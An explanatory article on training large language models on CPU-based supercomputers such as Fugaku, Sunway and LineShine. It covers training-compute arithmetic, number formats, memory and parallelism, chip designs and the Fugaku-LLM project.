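# Training Large Language Models on CPU-Based Supercomputers

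## What does training a language model demand of a computer?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers nearly always train such models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. A few of the world's largest supercomputers are CPU-based. They have no accelerators, so the processors that run the operating system and programs also do all the arithmetic.

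Researchers have trained large neural networks on three of these machines: Fugaku in Japan, the new Sunway machine in China (the successor to Sunway TaihuLight), and LineShine in Shenzhen. LineShine ranked first in the world and Fugaku ninth in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the top ten in November. The Sunway machine fits the definition a little loosely. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a combustion study that used it, describes it as heterogeneous, but each of its nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) has a single CPU chip and no accelerator.

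People train language models on CPUs mostly because CPUs are what they can get. Japan already had Fugaku when GPUs ran short worldwide, and Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) gives that shortage as a reason for using the national supercomputer to train Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model. In China, US export controls restrict the purchase of advanced AI chips, and Shenzhen Government Online describes LineShine as an all-CPU system with entirely domestic hardware and software. Neither reason implies that CPUs are especially good at training, because their suitability depends on the work that training involves.

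### The arithmetic of a training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network's layers turn a batch of text into predictions, and a number called the loss measures how wrong they are. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Then the optimizer, the rule for changing the parameters, shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, which take up memory.

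Nearly all of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. The network represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and a layer transforms the list by multiplying it by a grid of parameters called a weight matrix. A batch holds many tokens, so their lists form a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two together. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations in one layer of BERT, an early language model.

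This makes the total easy to estimate. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Take a weight matrix with *n* parameters:

- In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is 2*n* FLOP.
- The backward pass needs the gradient for the weights themselves, another product of the same size: 2*n*.
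- It also needs the gradient for the layer's inputs, so that the layer before can compute its own: 2*n* again.

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a report on a model of satellite data, sets out the same sum, 6*n* FLOP per token. Adding up all the matrices and all the tokens gives the training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) brought the rule into common use. The distinction between active and total parameters matters for a mixture of experts (MoE), a model in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. A trillion-parameter MoE that activates 20 billion parameters per token needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary 20-billion-parameter model.

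The rule leaves out some of the computation. Attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another, multiplies matrices that contain no parameters, and this takes more computation as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the extra computation at roughly T/(8W) of the rest, for a text of T tokens and a model whose lists are W numbers long. With T = 2,048 and W = 5,120, that is 5%. The optimizer update adds even less because it happens once per step, not once per token, and Kaplan and colleagues' batches already held half a million tokens.

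For Fugaku-LLM, Tokyo Tech gives 13 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens:

C = 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.8 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives training time as this total divided by the machine's sustained speed. The job takes 34 days at 10 petaflop/s (10^16 FLOP per second) and would take a little over eight hours at one exaflop/s (10^18).

### Number formats and utilisation

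A processor's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulation traditionally uses 64 bits (FP64), because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers, and most training arithmetic now uses 16 bits or fewer. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16 and BF16. FP16 keeps more digits but covers a narrow range, so very small gradients can turn into zero. BF16 covers the same range as the 32-bit format, FP32, but keeps only two or three significant digits.

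The same circuits and wires can handle more numbers at once if the numbers are shorter. On Fugaku, halving the length of each number doubles the speed. Fujitsu's *Specifications* lists 488 petaflop/s for the whole machine in FP64, 977 in FP32 and 1,950 in FP16, at the normal clock speed.

Some parts of training need more than 16 bits, though. BF16 has no value between 1 and about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at exactly 1, and an optimizer could repeat such a small change thousands of times without making progress. Mixed-precision training avoids this by doing the multiplications in 16 bits while keeping a master copy of the weights, and the optimizer's averages, in FP32.

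Fujitsu's figures are peak throughput, the speed the hardware could reach in theory with every arithmetic circuit busy on every clock tick. Sustained throughput is the average of a real run. On Linpack, the FP64 benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking, LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflop/s out of a peak of 2.736, or 80%. Language-model training gets nowhere near that on most machines. The usual measure for it is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

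MFU = (tokens per second × 6N) ÷ (peak FLOP/s)

The numerator of MFU includes only the arithmetic that the model's mathematics requires. If the software discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later, the numerator excludes the repeated work. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations performed from 6N to 8N per token, so hardware running at 40% of peak would have an MFU of 30%.

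*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests aiming for above 40%. Actual runs can fall well short of this, even on new GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running on Nvidia's B300, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines the denominator of MFU as the peak for the number format in use. Using another format's peak can change the result several times over. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, trained an image-compression model in BF16 on 40,960 of LineShine's processors and sustained 1.54 exaflop/s. Each processor has a BF16 peak of 240 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 floating-point operations per second), so the combined peak is 9.83 exaflop/s and the MFU is 15.7%, the figure they report. The FP64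 peak is only 60.3 teraflop/s per processor. Dividing by the combined FP64 peak would give 62%, which is meaningless because the run did its arithmetic in BF16.

The mismatch can also arise on GPUs. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic and reports 86.3% "bfloat16 model FLOP utilization". This figure is relative to the chip's 16-bit peak, and the 4-bit peak is much higher, so it does not mean that the 4-bit circuits were busy 86.3% of the time. The 4-bit run processed 37,200 tokens per second, compared with 18,800 for Hu's ordinary BF16 run on the same accelerator, which works out to about 44% utilization by the same measure.

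"Peak" can mean the hardware's theoretical maximum speed or the fastest speed measured during a run. Zhang and colleagues use the second meaning when they report that their run "peaks" at 2.16 exaflop/s, less than a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

### Memory

A processor also has to hold the model while it trains, and training takes far more room than the finished model does. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemised the memory for mixed-precision training with Adam, in bytes per parameter:

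| What the machine stores | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the multiplications | FP16 | 2 |
| Gradients | FP16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | FP32 | 8 |
| Total | | 16 |

Training entirely in FP32 also takes 16 bytes per parameter (4 for weights, 4 for gradients, 8 for Adam), so mixed precision makes training faster but doesn't reduce this part of the memory.

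Training a 13-billion-parameter model therefore takes 208 GB of memory. One Fugaku node has 32 GB, so the model has to be spread over at least seven nodes. The 16-bit weights alone take up 26 GB and would just fit on one node, which is why a machine can sometimes run a model that it cannot train.

That count leaves out the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. They grow with the batch as well as the model. For GPT-2, with only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of a thousand tokens each. Keeping only some of the activations and recomputing the rest cut this to about 8 GB but required a third more arithmetic.

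The 13,824 nodes that trained Fugaku-LLM have some 475 TB of memory in total, over two thousand times what the model state needs. The problem is that this memory is split into small, separate pieces across the nodes.

Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic circuits, sets another limit. Fugaku uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks next to the processor. It delivers 1,024 GB per second to each node, which can do 12,288 billion FP16 operations per second. The node therefore has to perform 12 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its circuits busy.

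Large matrix multiplications easily exceed this threshold because they use each number many times. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in FP16 takes about 1,365 operations per byte, if each matrix crosses the memory connection once. Adding a constant to every number in a list takes only one operation for every two bytes read and two written. At that rate, the memory connection would limit a Fugaku node to about 2% of its peak.

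Every layer contains some operations of this second kind. In Ivanov and colleagues' measurements on Nvidia V100 GPUs, matrix multiplications accounted for 99.8% of the FLOP but only 61% of the time. They recovered some of the lost time by merging small operations and rearranging data in memory, which made the layer train 1.3 times as fast. A processor's peak speed at matrix multiplication is therefore a weaker guide to training speed than one might expect, on both GPUs and CPUs.

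### Splitting the work across nodes

Since no single node can hold the model or finish the job in a reasonable time, engineers divide the training among many nodes. They can do this in four main ways, and large runs usually combine several.

**Data parallelism** gives each node a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The copies must apply the same update, so after the backward pass the nodes average their gradients through an all-reduce, which sums the gradients from all nodes and returns the total to each. In the standard method, each of K nodes sends 2(K−1)/K times the size of the gradients (Mehta, 2026, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*). This factor approaches 2 as K grows, so the traffic per node hardly depends on the number of nodes. With many nodes and 26 GB of gradients, each node sends nearly 52 GB per step.

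Keeping a full copy of the training state on every node wastes memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues' ZeRO method removes this duplication. Each node keeps only a slice of the state and fetches the other weights when it needs them. In Mehta's example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight devices, this reduces the state on each device from 1,120 GB to 140 GB but increases traffic between devices by half.

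**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices across nodes. Each node multiplies by its own slice, and the nodes must combine their partial results, again by all-reduce, before the computation can continue. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so it needs very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two GPU servers this way, each GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak speed.

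**Pipeline parallelism** gives each node a run of consecutive layers. Nodes only pass activations forward and gradients back, so there is little traffic, but they have to wait for one another. The last node is idle until the first activations reach it, and the first node is idle from the end of its forward work until gradients come back. Engineers shorten these waits by feeding the batch through in small pieces. With four nodes and 12 pieces, a pass takes 15 time slots, and each node is idle for three of them, or 20% of the time.

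**Expert parallelism** spreads an MoE model's experts across nodes. Each MoE layer then needs two all-to-all exchanges, one to send tokens to their experts and one to bring them back. In an all-to-all, every node sends different data to every other node. With 1,000 nodes, that makes 999,000 separate transfers, which can congest a network that handles an all-reduce well.

All this communication determines how much a machine gains from extra nodes. Strong scaling describes what happens when the problem stays the same size as nodes are added, and weak scaling what happens when the problem grows with the machine. Suppose one node needs a second for each text in a batch, and that averaging the gradients takes two seconds on any larger number of nodes:

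| Nodes | Strong scaling: 64 texts in total | Speed-up | Weak scaling: 64 texts per node | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 s | 1 | 64 s | 1 |
| 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 s | 6.4 | 64 + 2 = 66 s | 7.8 |
| 64 | 1 + 2 = 3 s | 21 | 64 + 2 = 66 s | 62 |

On the same hardware, efficiency at 64 nodes is 33% under strong scaling and 97% under weak scaling. Data parallelism often gives good results when each node has plenty of work. In *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025) found roughly linear speed-up to 128 nodes with 256 GPUs for models of at most 350 million parameters, but they do not say which kind of scaling they measured.

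Weak scaling tends to overstate how well a machine can train a model, because a training run cannot usefully enlarge its batch forever. Beyond what Kaplan and colleagues call the critical batch size, extra text in each step helps the model learn little more. The large language-model runs that Zhang and colleagues list used batches of about 4 to 20 million tokens.

This limit is a problem for machines with many small nodes. If eight nodes share each copy of a model, 13,824 nodes hold 1,728 copies. A batch of 4 million tokens, split into texts of 2,048 tokens, contains about 1,950 texts, or just over one per copy. Each group of eight nodes then has little arithmetic to do between gradient exchanges and almost no texts to fill a pipeline. A cluster of fewer, faster processors, each with more memory, would need fewer copies and could give each one more of the batch.

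## How do the processors in CPU-based supercomputers do AI arithmetic?

In 16-bit arithmetic, Fugaku's A64FX processor peaks at 12.3 teraflop/s, the new Sunway machine's SW26010-Pro at 55.3 and LineShine's LX2 at about 240. These speeds differ mostly because the chips have different numbers of cores (parts that each run their own stream of instructions) and because each core can do a different amount of a matrix multiplication per clock cycle.

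Multiplying two 8 × 8 matrices, A and B, shows how each chip does this arithmetic. Each of the 64 numbers in the result, C, is a sum of eight products, so computing C takes 512 multiplications and 512 additions, or 1,024 FLOP. All three chips have 512-bit registers, the small stores from which the arithmetic circuits take their inputs. Each register holds eight FP64 numbers. Training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits, so a register holds more of them, but the procedure is much the same.

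### A64FX: one row at a time

The A64FX has 48 compute cores and 32 GB of second-generation high-bandwidth memory (HBM2). Its cores use the Arm instruction set with the Scalable Vector Extension (SVE). SVE instructions run on a vector unit, a circuit that applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. SVE supports registers of various lengths, and Fujitsu chose 512 bits.

A vector unit can build C row by row. For the first row:

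1. The core loads the first row of B into a register.
2. It copies the first number in A's first row into all eight places of a second register.
3. One instruction multiplies the two registers place by place and adds the results to a third register, which accumulates the row of C.
4. The core repeats this with the second row of B and the second number in A's row, and so on up to the eighth.

Each multiply-add instruction does 16 FLOP, so a row of C takes eight instructions and the whole block takes 64. An A64FX core has two vector units, so it needs at least 32 ticks for the block.

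The A64FX has no matrix engine, so it does all the matrix multiplication in training with vector instructions. Each vector register holds 32 FP16 values or eight FP64 values, which is why Fugaku's FP16 peak is four times its FP64 peak.

### SW26010-Pro: a grid of small cores

The Sunway chip has 390 cores in six groups connected by a ring network. Each group has one managing core and 64 computing cores in an 8 × 8 grid. The managing core looks after memory and other resources and assigns tasks to the computing cores (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022, *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method*). On the previous chip, the SW26010, the computing cores were simpler than the managing core and could run only in user mode, without an operating system's privileges, according to *MD Simulation of Hundred-Billion-Metal-Atom Cascade Collision on Sunway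 Taihulight* (2021).

A Sunway computing core works mainly from 256 KB of local memory. The programmer decides what goes into it and when, whereas most CPUs keep recently used data in caches that the hardware fills automatically. On the older chip, cores in the same row or column of the grid sent each other messages over dedicated wires, as *swCaffe* (2019) describes. The new chip replaces this with remote memory access, which lets one core reach another's local memory, according to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021).

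The grid suits matrix multiplication. In the example, each core holds one number from A and one from B, and computes one number in C. In the first step, the cores in the first column send their numbers from A along their rows, and the cores in the first row send their numbers from B down their columns. Every core multiplies the number sent along its row by the number sent down its column and adds the result to its running total. The second step does the same with the second column and second row, and after eight steps C is complete. Each core uses 16 numbers but fetches only two from main memory.

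Each core holds a block of a much larger matrix and multiplies blocks with its own vector unit, because working on single numbers would waste the hardware. Suppose the blocks are 128 × 128 in FP16, at 32 KB each. Multiplying two blocks takes 4.2 million FLOP, and fetching them from main memory moves about 65,500 bytes. If each core fetched all its own blocks, it would do 64 FLOP per byte. Sharing across the grid lets eight cores use each block, which raises the ratio to 512. The chip needs 180 FLOP per byte to run at its FP16 peak, so with blocks of this size it can reach that peak only if the cores share.

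This chip's peak arithmetic speed is about the same in FP64 and FP32, but four times as high in FP16. Its FP64 peak is 13.8 teraflop/s, and *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) gives 14 for FP32. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* reports a similar gain from FP16 in practice. Changing a neural network's linear layers from FP32 to FP16 made them 4.24 times as fast on Sunway, but only 2.13 times as fast on Fugaku. Any part of training that has to stay in FP32 is therefore relatively slow on the Sunway machine.

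### LX2: a whole block at once

The LX2 has 304 cores on two dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package), and each die has four clusters of 38 cores. Every core has SVE and a matrix engine, a circuit that handles a whole block of a matrix multiplication with one instruction. The engine's instructions belong to another Arm extension, the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME).

SME works by outer products. The outer product of a column of eight numbers and a row of eight numbers is the 8 × 8 table of every number in the column times every number in the row. C is the sum of eight such tables, one for each column of A paired with the matching row of B:

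C = a₁ ⊗ b₁ + a₂ ⊗ b₂ + … + a₈ ⊗ b₈

Here aₖ is the *k*th column of A, bₖ is the *k*th row of B, and ⊗ is the outer product. The core loads a₁ and b₁ into two registers. One instruction then forms all 64 products and adds them to 64 running totals in a special store called ZA. The whole block takes eight of these instructions, compared with 64 on a vector unit. The work is done in the same order as on Sunway's grid, but by 64 small circuits inside one core instead of 64 cores.

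The published peak fits this account. One FP64 outer product is 128 FLOP, so 304 cores each doing one per tick at 1.55 GHz, the clock speed listed by TOP500, would reach 60.3 teraflop/s. At that rate, the 8 × 8 block takes eight ticks. In *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) put the matrix engine's peak at about four times that of the LX2's vector units. In 16-bit arithmetic, the LX2 is nearly 20 times as fast as the A64FX, because it has 6.3 times as many cores and each does four times as much per tick, though at a somewhat slower clock.

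SME can multiply FP16 or BF16 inputs and keep the running totals in FP32, as *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (2025) explains. This suits mixed-precision training because rounding errors build up in long sums. SME keeps the totals in ZA, which has room for four 16 × 16 tiles of FP32 values.

Software has to use several tiles at once to reach full speed, because an outer product takes a few clock cycles to finish and the next one can't add to the same tile until it does. *Hello SME! Generating Fast Matrix Multiplication Kernels Using the Scalable Matrix Extension* (2024) measured the effect on Apple's M4, a laptop and tablet chip that also has SME. A core reached 2,009 gigaflop/s in FP32 when the program rotated among four tiles, and 502 when it used one.

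Small matrices also use the engine inefficiently. A 5 × 5 block fills 25 of the 256 places in a 16 × 16 tile but takes as long to process as a full tile. In earthquake-wave simulations, Wang and colleagues found that a straightforward SME version often had little advantage over vector code until they packed several small matrices together. This should matter less for language models, whose weight matrices are far larger than a tile.

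The matrix engine computes only outer products, so the vector units do the rest. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) gives the example of softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into proportions. He reports more than 40% utilisation of the matrix engines across a range of calculations, and up to 1.59 times as many instructions per clock cycle when programs interleave matrix and vector work.

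### An early case against matrix engines

In 2020, six years before LineShine topped the rankings, it was far from clear that supercomputers needed matrix engines. A group based largely at RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, examined whether chip designers should use the silicon for something else. Their paper, *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2021), profiled 77 scientific computing benchmarks. Only ten multiplied dense matrices, either directly or through a library. Averaged over all 77, matrix multiplication took up 3.5% of the running time.

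Domke and colleagues then estimated that a matrix engine with a fourfold speed-up would have saved 5.3% of the machine's time on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. Even an infinitely fast engine would have saved only 7.1%, because it would not have sped up any other work. For a hypothetical future machine that spent a fifth of its time on AI, they estimated that a fourfold speed-up would save 23.8%. They saw little reason for supercomputing centres to pursue more and faster matrix engines, but warned against dismissing the engines too early.

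But they also reported that BERT ran 3.4 times as fast on an Nvidia V100 GPU in mixed precision with matrix engines as in FP32, so their conclusion depended heavily on how much AI a supercomputer would run. The conclusion was also based on existing programs, and programmers have since rewritten some simulations to suit the new hardware. In *Matrix-PIC*, Rao, Cui and colleagues (2026) rewrote the slowest step of a plasma simulation as outer products, which made it run twice as fast on the LX2 as their best vector version.

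### Keeping the arithmetic units busy

The A64FX must do 12 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the other two chips must do far more. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in a 16-bit format takes 2*n*³ operations and involves three matrices of 2*n*² bytes each, so it provides at most *n*/3 operations per byte. The last column below uses this limit to give the smallest square matrices that could keep each chip busy.

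| Chip and memory | 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOP needed per byte | Smallest matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX, HBM2 | 12.3 | 1,024 | 12 | 36 × 36 |
| SW26010-Pro, DDR4 | 55.3 | 307 | 180 | 540 × 540 |
| LX2, HBM | 240 | 4,000 | 60 | 180 × 180 |
| LX2, DDR | 240 | about 240 | about 1,000 | 3,000 × 3,000 |

DDR, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, holds more data than HBM but is slower. The figures assume that each matrix moves between memory and the processor only once, but real programs usually have to fetch some blocks again.

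Matrices in large language models are typically thousands of numbers wide, so memory need not limit how fast they are multiplied on any of these chips, except perhaps when an LX2 works straight from DDR. Memory does limit the other operations. Adding a constant to every number in a list, which limits an A64FX to about 2% of its peak, would limit an LX2 to 0.4% and a SW26010-Pro to 0.14%. The Sunway chip would do this less than a third as fast as the A64FX, even though its peak is 4.5 times as high. Liang and colleagues, who ran neural networks for quantum physics on the Sunway machine, expected their code to perform better on Fugaku because of its faster memory.

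The share of its peak speed that LineShine reaches varies widely between benchmarks. Dongarra reports 7.92 exaflop/s, or 73% of the machine's 16-bit peak, on HPL-MxP, which solves a huge set of equations largely by multiplying dense matrices in 16-bit arithmetic. On HPCG, which depends mainly on memory speed, the machine reached 22 petaflop/s, or 0.8% of its FP64 peak. Dongarra gives 2.8% for Fugaku on the same test.

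Neural networks fall somewhere in between. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* compares all three chips on the same networks, using a 256-node pilot system for the LX2. After tuning, the networks ran at 40.0% of peak on Sunway, 40.2% on Fugaku and 42.6% on the pilot. Much of the tuning went into GeLU, a function that many language models also apply between layers. None of the chips had fast hardware for the underlying function used to calculate GeLU, which took up about half the time on Sunway and Fugaku until the team replaced it with a lookup table. These measurements are for networks that had already been trained. Training adds a backward pass, an optimizer and the exchange of gradients between nodes, so I would treat 40% as closer to an upper limit for training than a forecast.

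On the LX2, HBM bandwidth falls with distance from the cores using it. Each cluster of 38 cores has its own 4 GB of HBM. Zhang and colleagues measured 450 GB/s from a cluster's own HBM, 230 GB/s from elsewhere on the same die, 170 GB/s from the other die and 45 GB/s from the other processor in the node. Programmers therefore tend to treat each cluster as a separate small computer. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a particle-physics study, ran one process per cluster and kept each process's data in its cluster's HBM.

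At 16 bytes per parameter, 4 GB holds the training state of only 250 million parameters. The rest has to go in DDR, where each cluster has another 32 GB. Wang and colleagues report 120 GB/s for the DDR on each die, so the chip's DDR has about a seventeenth of the bandwidth of its HBM. A separate engine on each die copies data between the two memories while the cores compute, so a program can fetch the next batch of data while it works on the current one. This hides the delay if there is enough arithmetic to do in the meantime.

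### The complete machines

Fugaku makes up for its slower processor with numbers, and LineShine does the reverse.

| | Fugaku | New Sunway machine | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 158,976 | 102,400 to 107,520 | 22,680 |
| Processors per node | 1 A64FX | 1 SW26010-Pro | 2 LX2 |
| Cores | 7.6 million | 39.9 to 41.9 million | 13.8 million |
| Memory per node | 32 GB HBM2 | 96 GB DDR4 | 64 GB HBM, 512 GB DDR5 |
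| Total memory | 5.1 PB | 9.8 to 10.3 PB | 13.1 PB |
| Network | Tofu Interconnect D, a six-dimensional mesh/torus | Fat tree, narrowing 16:3 | LingQi, a fat tree with 1.6 Tb/s per node |
| FP64 peak (exaflop/s) | 0.54 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | 2.1 | 5.7 to 5.9 | 10.9 |

Fugaku's peaks here are for its top clock speed, and are about 10% lower at its normal speed. The Sunway figures are ranges because sources give different sizes for the machine. The flame study gives 102,400 nodes, while *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* reports a run on 107,520 processors.

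Published figures for LineShine also conflict in several places:

- **Nodes.** Early papers, such as *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), call 20,480 nodes the full machine. The TOP500 run used 22,680, and Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, give the same total. Most likely the machine grew, or the early users did not have all of it.
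- **Cores.** TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* gives 2.45 million cores for 40,960 processors. At 304 cores each, the correct figure is 12.45 million, so a digit seems to have gone missing. All 22,680 nodes have 13,789,440 cores, which matches the TOP500 entry.
- **HBM.** Dongarra's report gives 32 GB per processor in one place and 64 GB in another. The technical papers consistently give 32 GB, and his own memory table has 64 GB per *node*, so the larger figure is probably a slip.

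Fugaku and Sunway connect their nodes differently. Fugaku uses a torus, in which each node has direct links to its neighbours and data for distant nodes passes through others on the way. Sunway uses a fat tree, which connects nodes through layers of switches, with higher-capacity connections towards the top. Sunway's tree has 48 upward links for every 256 nodes, so if all 256 sent data out of their group at once, each would get less than a fifth of its normal bandwidth. This limit can seriously slow the all-to-all exchanges in a mixture of experts, where most of the traffic may have to leave the group.

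Each LineShine node has eight 200 Gb/s connections, or 200 GB/s in total. At that rate, a node could send the 52 GB of gradient traffic for a 13-billion-parameter model in about a quarter of a second. Feng and colleagues measured up to 381 GB/s between nodes in both directions combined, close to the theoretical maximum of 400. Bandwidth across the whole network may be more limited. Dongarra gives at least 3.5 petabits per second between two halves of the machine, but half the nodes sending at full speed would need about 18. If 3.5 is near the true value, LineShine's network tree narrows about as much as Sunway's.

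### Are these really CPUs?

An obvious objection to calling LineShine an all-CPU machine is that its designers put the accelerator inside the processor, the LX2. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, says that one can think of the LX2 and recent Intel Xeons as "a kind of hybrid CPU-GPU complex" without the graphics. Rao and colleagues, who program the LX2, call its matrix engines "CPU-integrated accelerators". Dongarra quotes the machine's chief designer, Yutong Lu, describing the design as an "online-acceleration supercomputing architecture".

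The LX2 is still a CPU even though it has matrix engines, which are now an ordinary part of CPUs. *SMEPilot* (2026) lists Arm's version, SME, in Apple's M4 family, recent phone chips from MediaTek and Qualcomm, and newer Kunpeng 920 server processors. *Stencil Matrixization* (2023) notes that Intel and IBM have their own versions. The LX2's cores execute matrix instructions in the same instruction stream as ordinary ones, whereas a program using a separate GPU sends work to a device with its own memory and waits for the result.

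I find this convincing for the LX2 but less so for the Sunway chip, where 384 of the 390 cores do tasks that a managing core assigns. Liang and colleagues compare the local memory of these computing cores to the shared memory inside a GPU. Code that stays on the managing core gets very little of the chip's speed. In their tests, several memory-heavy operations ran 31 to 60 times as fast once they moved to the computing cores. However, both kinds of core use the same main memory, so data never has to cross a link between a host and a separate accelerator. It seems fair to call the chip a CPU with an accelerator built in, so a machine built from it still meets the definition of a CPU-based supercomputer, but only just.

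The label "CPU-based" matters most when people generalise from these machines. A typical server CPU without a matrix engine has neither the LX2's outer-product circuits nor Sunway's grid of computing cores, so good results on LineShine or Sunway would be weak evidence of how well such servers can train models. Fugaku is a better guide because its A64FX does all its arithmetic with vector units, although few servers have memory as fast.

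## How was Fugaku-LLM trained?

Seven Japanese organisations trained Fugaku-LLM on 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes and released it on 10 May 2024. Much of the project went into rewriting software, because the nodes have no matrix engines and Fugaku's designers had not planned for language models.

### Aims and partners

Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech), Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN announced the project in May 2023. According to Tokyo Tech (2023), they had time on Fugaku from 24 May 2023 to 31 March 2024, under a scheme that reserves part of the machine for government priorities. Nagoya University, the internet company CyberAgent and the start-up Kotoba Technologies joined on 15 August.

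Rio Yokota's group at Tokyo Tech led the project and worked out how to split the model across nodes. Fujitsu sped up the computation and ran the training, RIKEN worked on communication between nodes, and Kotoba adapted the training framework to Fugaku. Tohoku chose the model and gathered data, much of which came from CyberAgent. Nagoya studied whether the model could help generate 3D shapes.

The model was something of a by-product. In an interview published by Fujitsu (2023), its research director Kenichi Kobayashi said that the partners wanted to create an environment in which others could develop language models, and were not trying to build a Japanese ChatGPT. He estimated that Fugaku trained language models at 10% efficiency before the project, and hoped to reach 50%. On about 30,000 nodes, that would cut a training run the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10^23 FLOP) from 150 days to 30.

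Fugaku-LLM ended up much smaller than that, with a tenth of the compute and less than half the nodes. Kobayashi had said the team would start with a model about a tenth of the final size and work up. Fugaku-LLM has 13 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so it looks more like the planned first stage than the last. Tokyo Tech presents the size as a deliberate balance, since larger models are harder for others to run.

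### Model and data

The Hugging Face page for *Fugaku-LLM-13B* lists its architecture as GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019. The team trained the model from scratch on 380 billion tokens, or "about 400 billion" in the Japanese version of Tokyo Tech's release (2024). About 60% of the data was Japanese, and the rest was English, mathematics and code.

Fugaku-LLM's training data included roughly 230 billion tokens of Japanese, a lot by the standards of the time. *Development of Distributed Parallel Training Methods for Large Language Models* (2023), the team's slides for the science ministry, MEXT, lists the Japanese text then available to a national study group. Japanese Wikipedia had 1.4 billion tokens, and the Japanese part of mC4, a standard collection of web pages, had 136 billion.

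Because the team trained Fugaku-LLM from scratch, they knew all the data it had learned from. Most Japanese developers instead started with an open foreign model and trained it further on Japanese text. In the Japanese version of Tokyo Tech's 2023 announcement, Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University said he hoped for a model with traceable training data, so that researchers could study its biases and false statements. The team partly met that hope by publishing the model and the code, but Tokyo Tech describes CyberAgent's Japanese data as proprietary.

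### Getting deep-learning software onto the A64FX

The 2023 project built on several years of earlier work. Most researchers write neural networks in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy arithmetic to a library of fast routines. The best-known libraries suited Nvidia's GPUs or Intel's CPUs, neither of which Fugaku has. According to RIKEN, it signed an agreement with Fujitsu in November 2019 to build AI software for Fugaku, and started a project called DL4Fugaku to tune everything from the frameworks to the numerical libraries.

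The largest obstacle was in oneDNN, Intel's open-source deep-learning library, which generates machine code while a program runs. Its developers had written the code-generating routines in x86 instructions, which Arm processors such as the A64FX cannot execute. *A Binary Translator to Accelerate Development of Deep Learning Processing Library* (Kawakami, Kurihara et al., 2022) puts the code that needed rewriting at several tens of thousands of lines.

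They avoided most of the rewriting with a translator that works during the run:

1. oneDNN generates x86 instructions for a routine, just as it would on an Intel chip.
2. The translator converts them into Arm instructions.
3. The A64FX executes the converted code.

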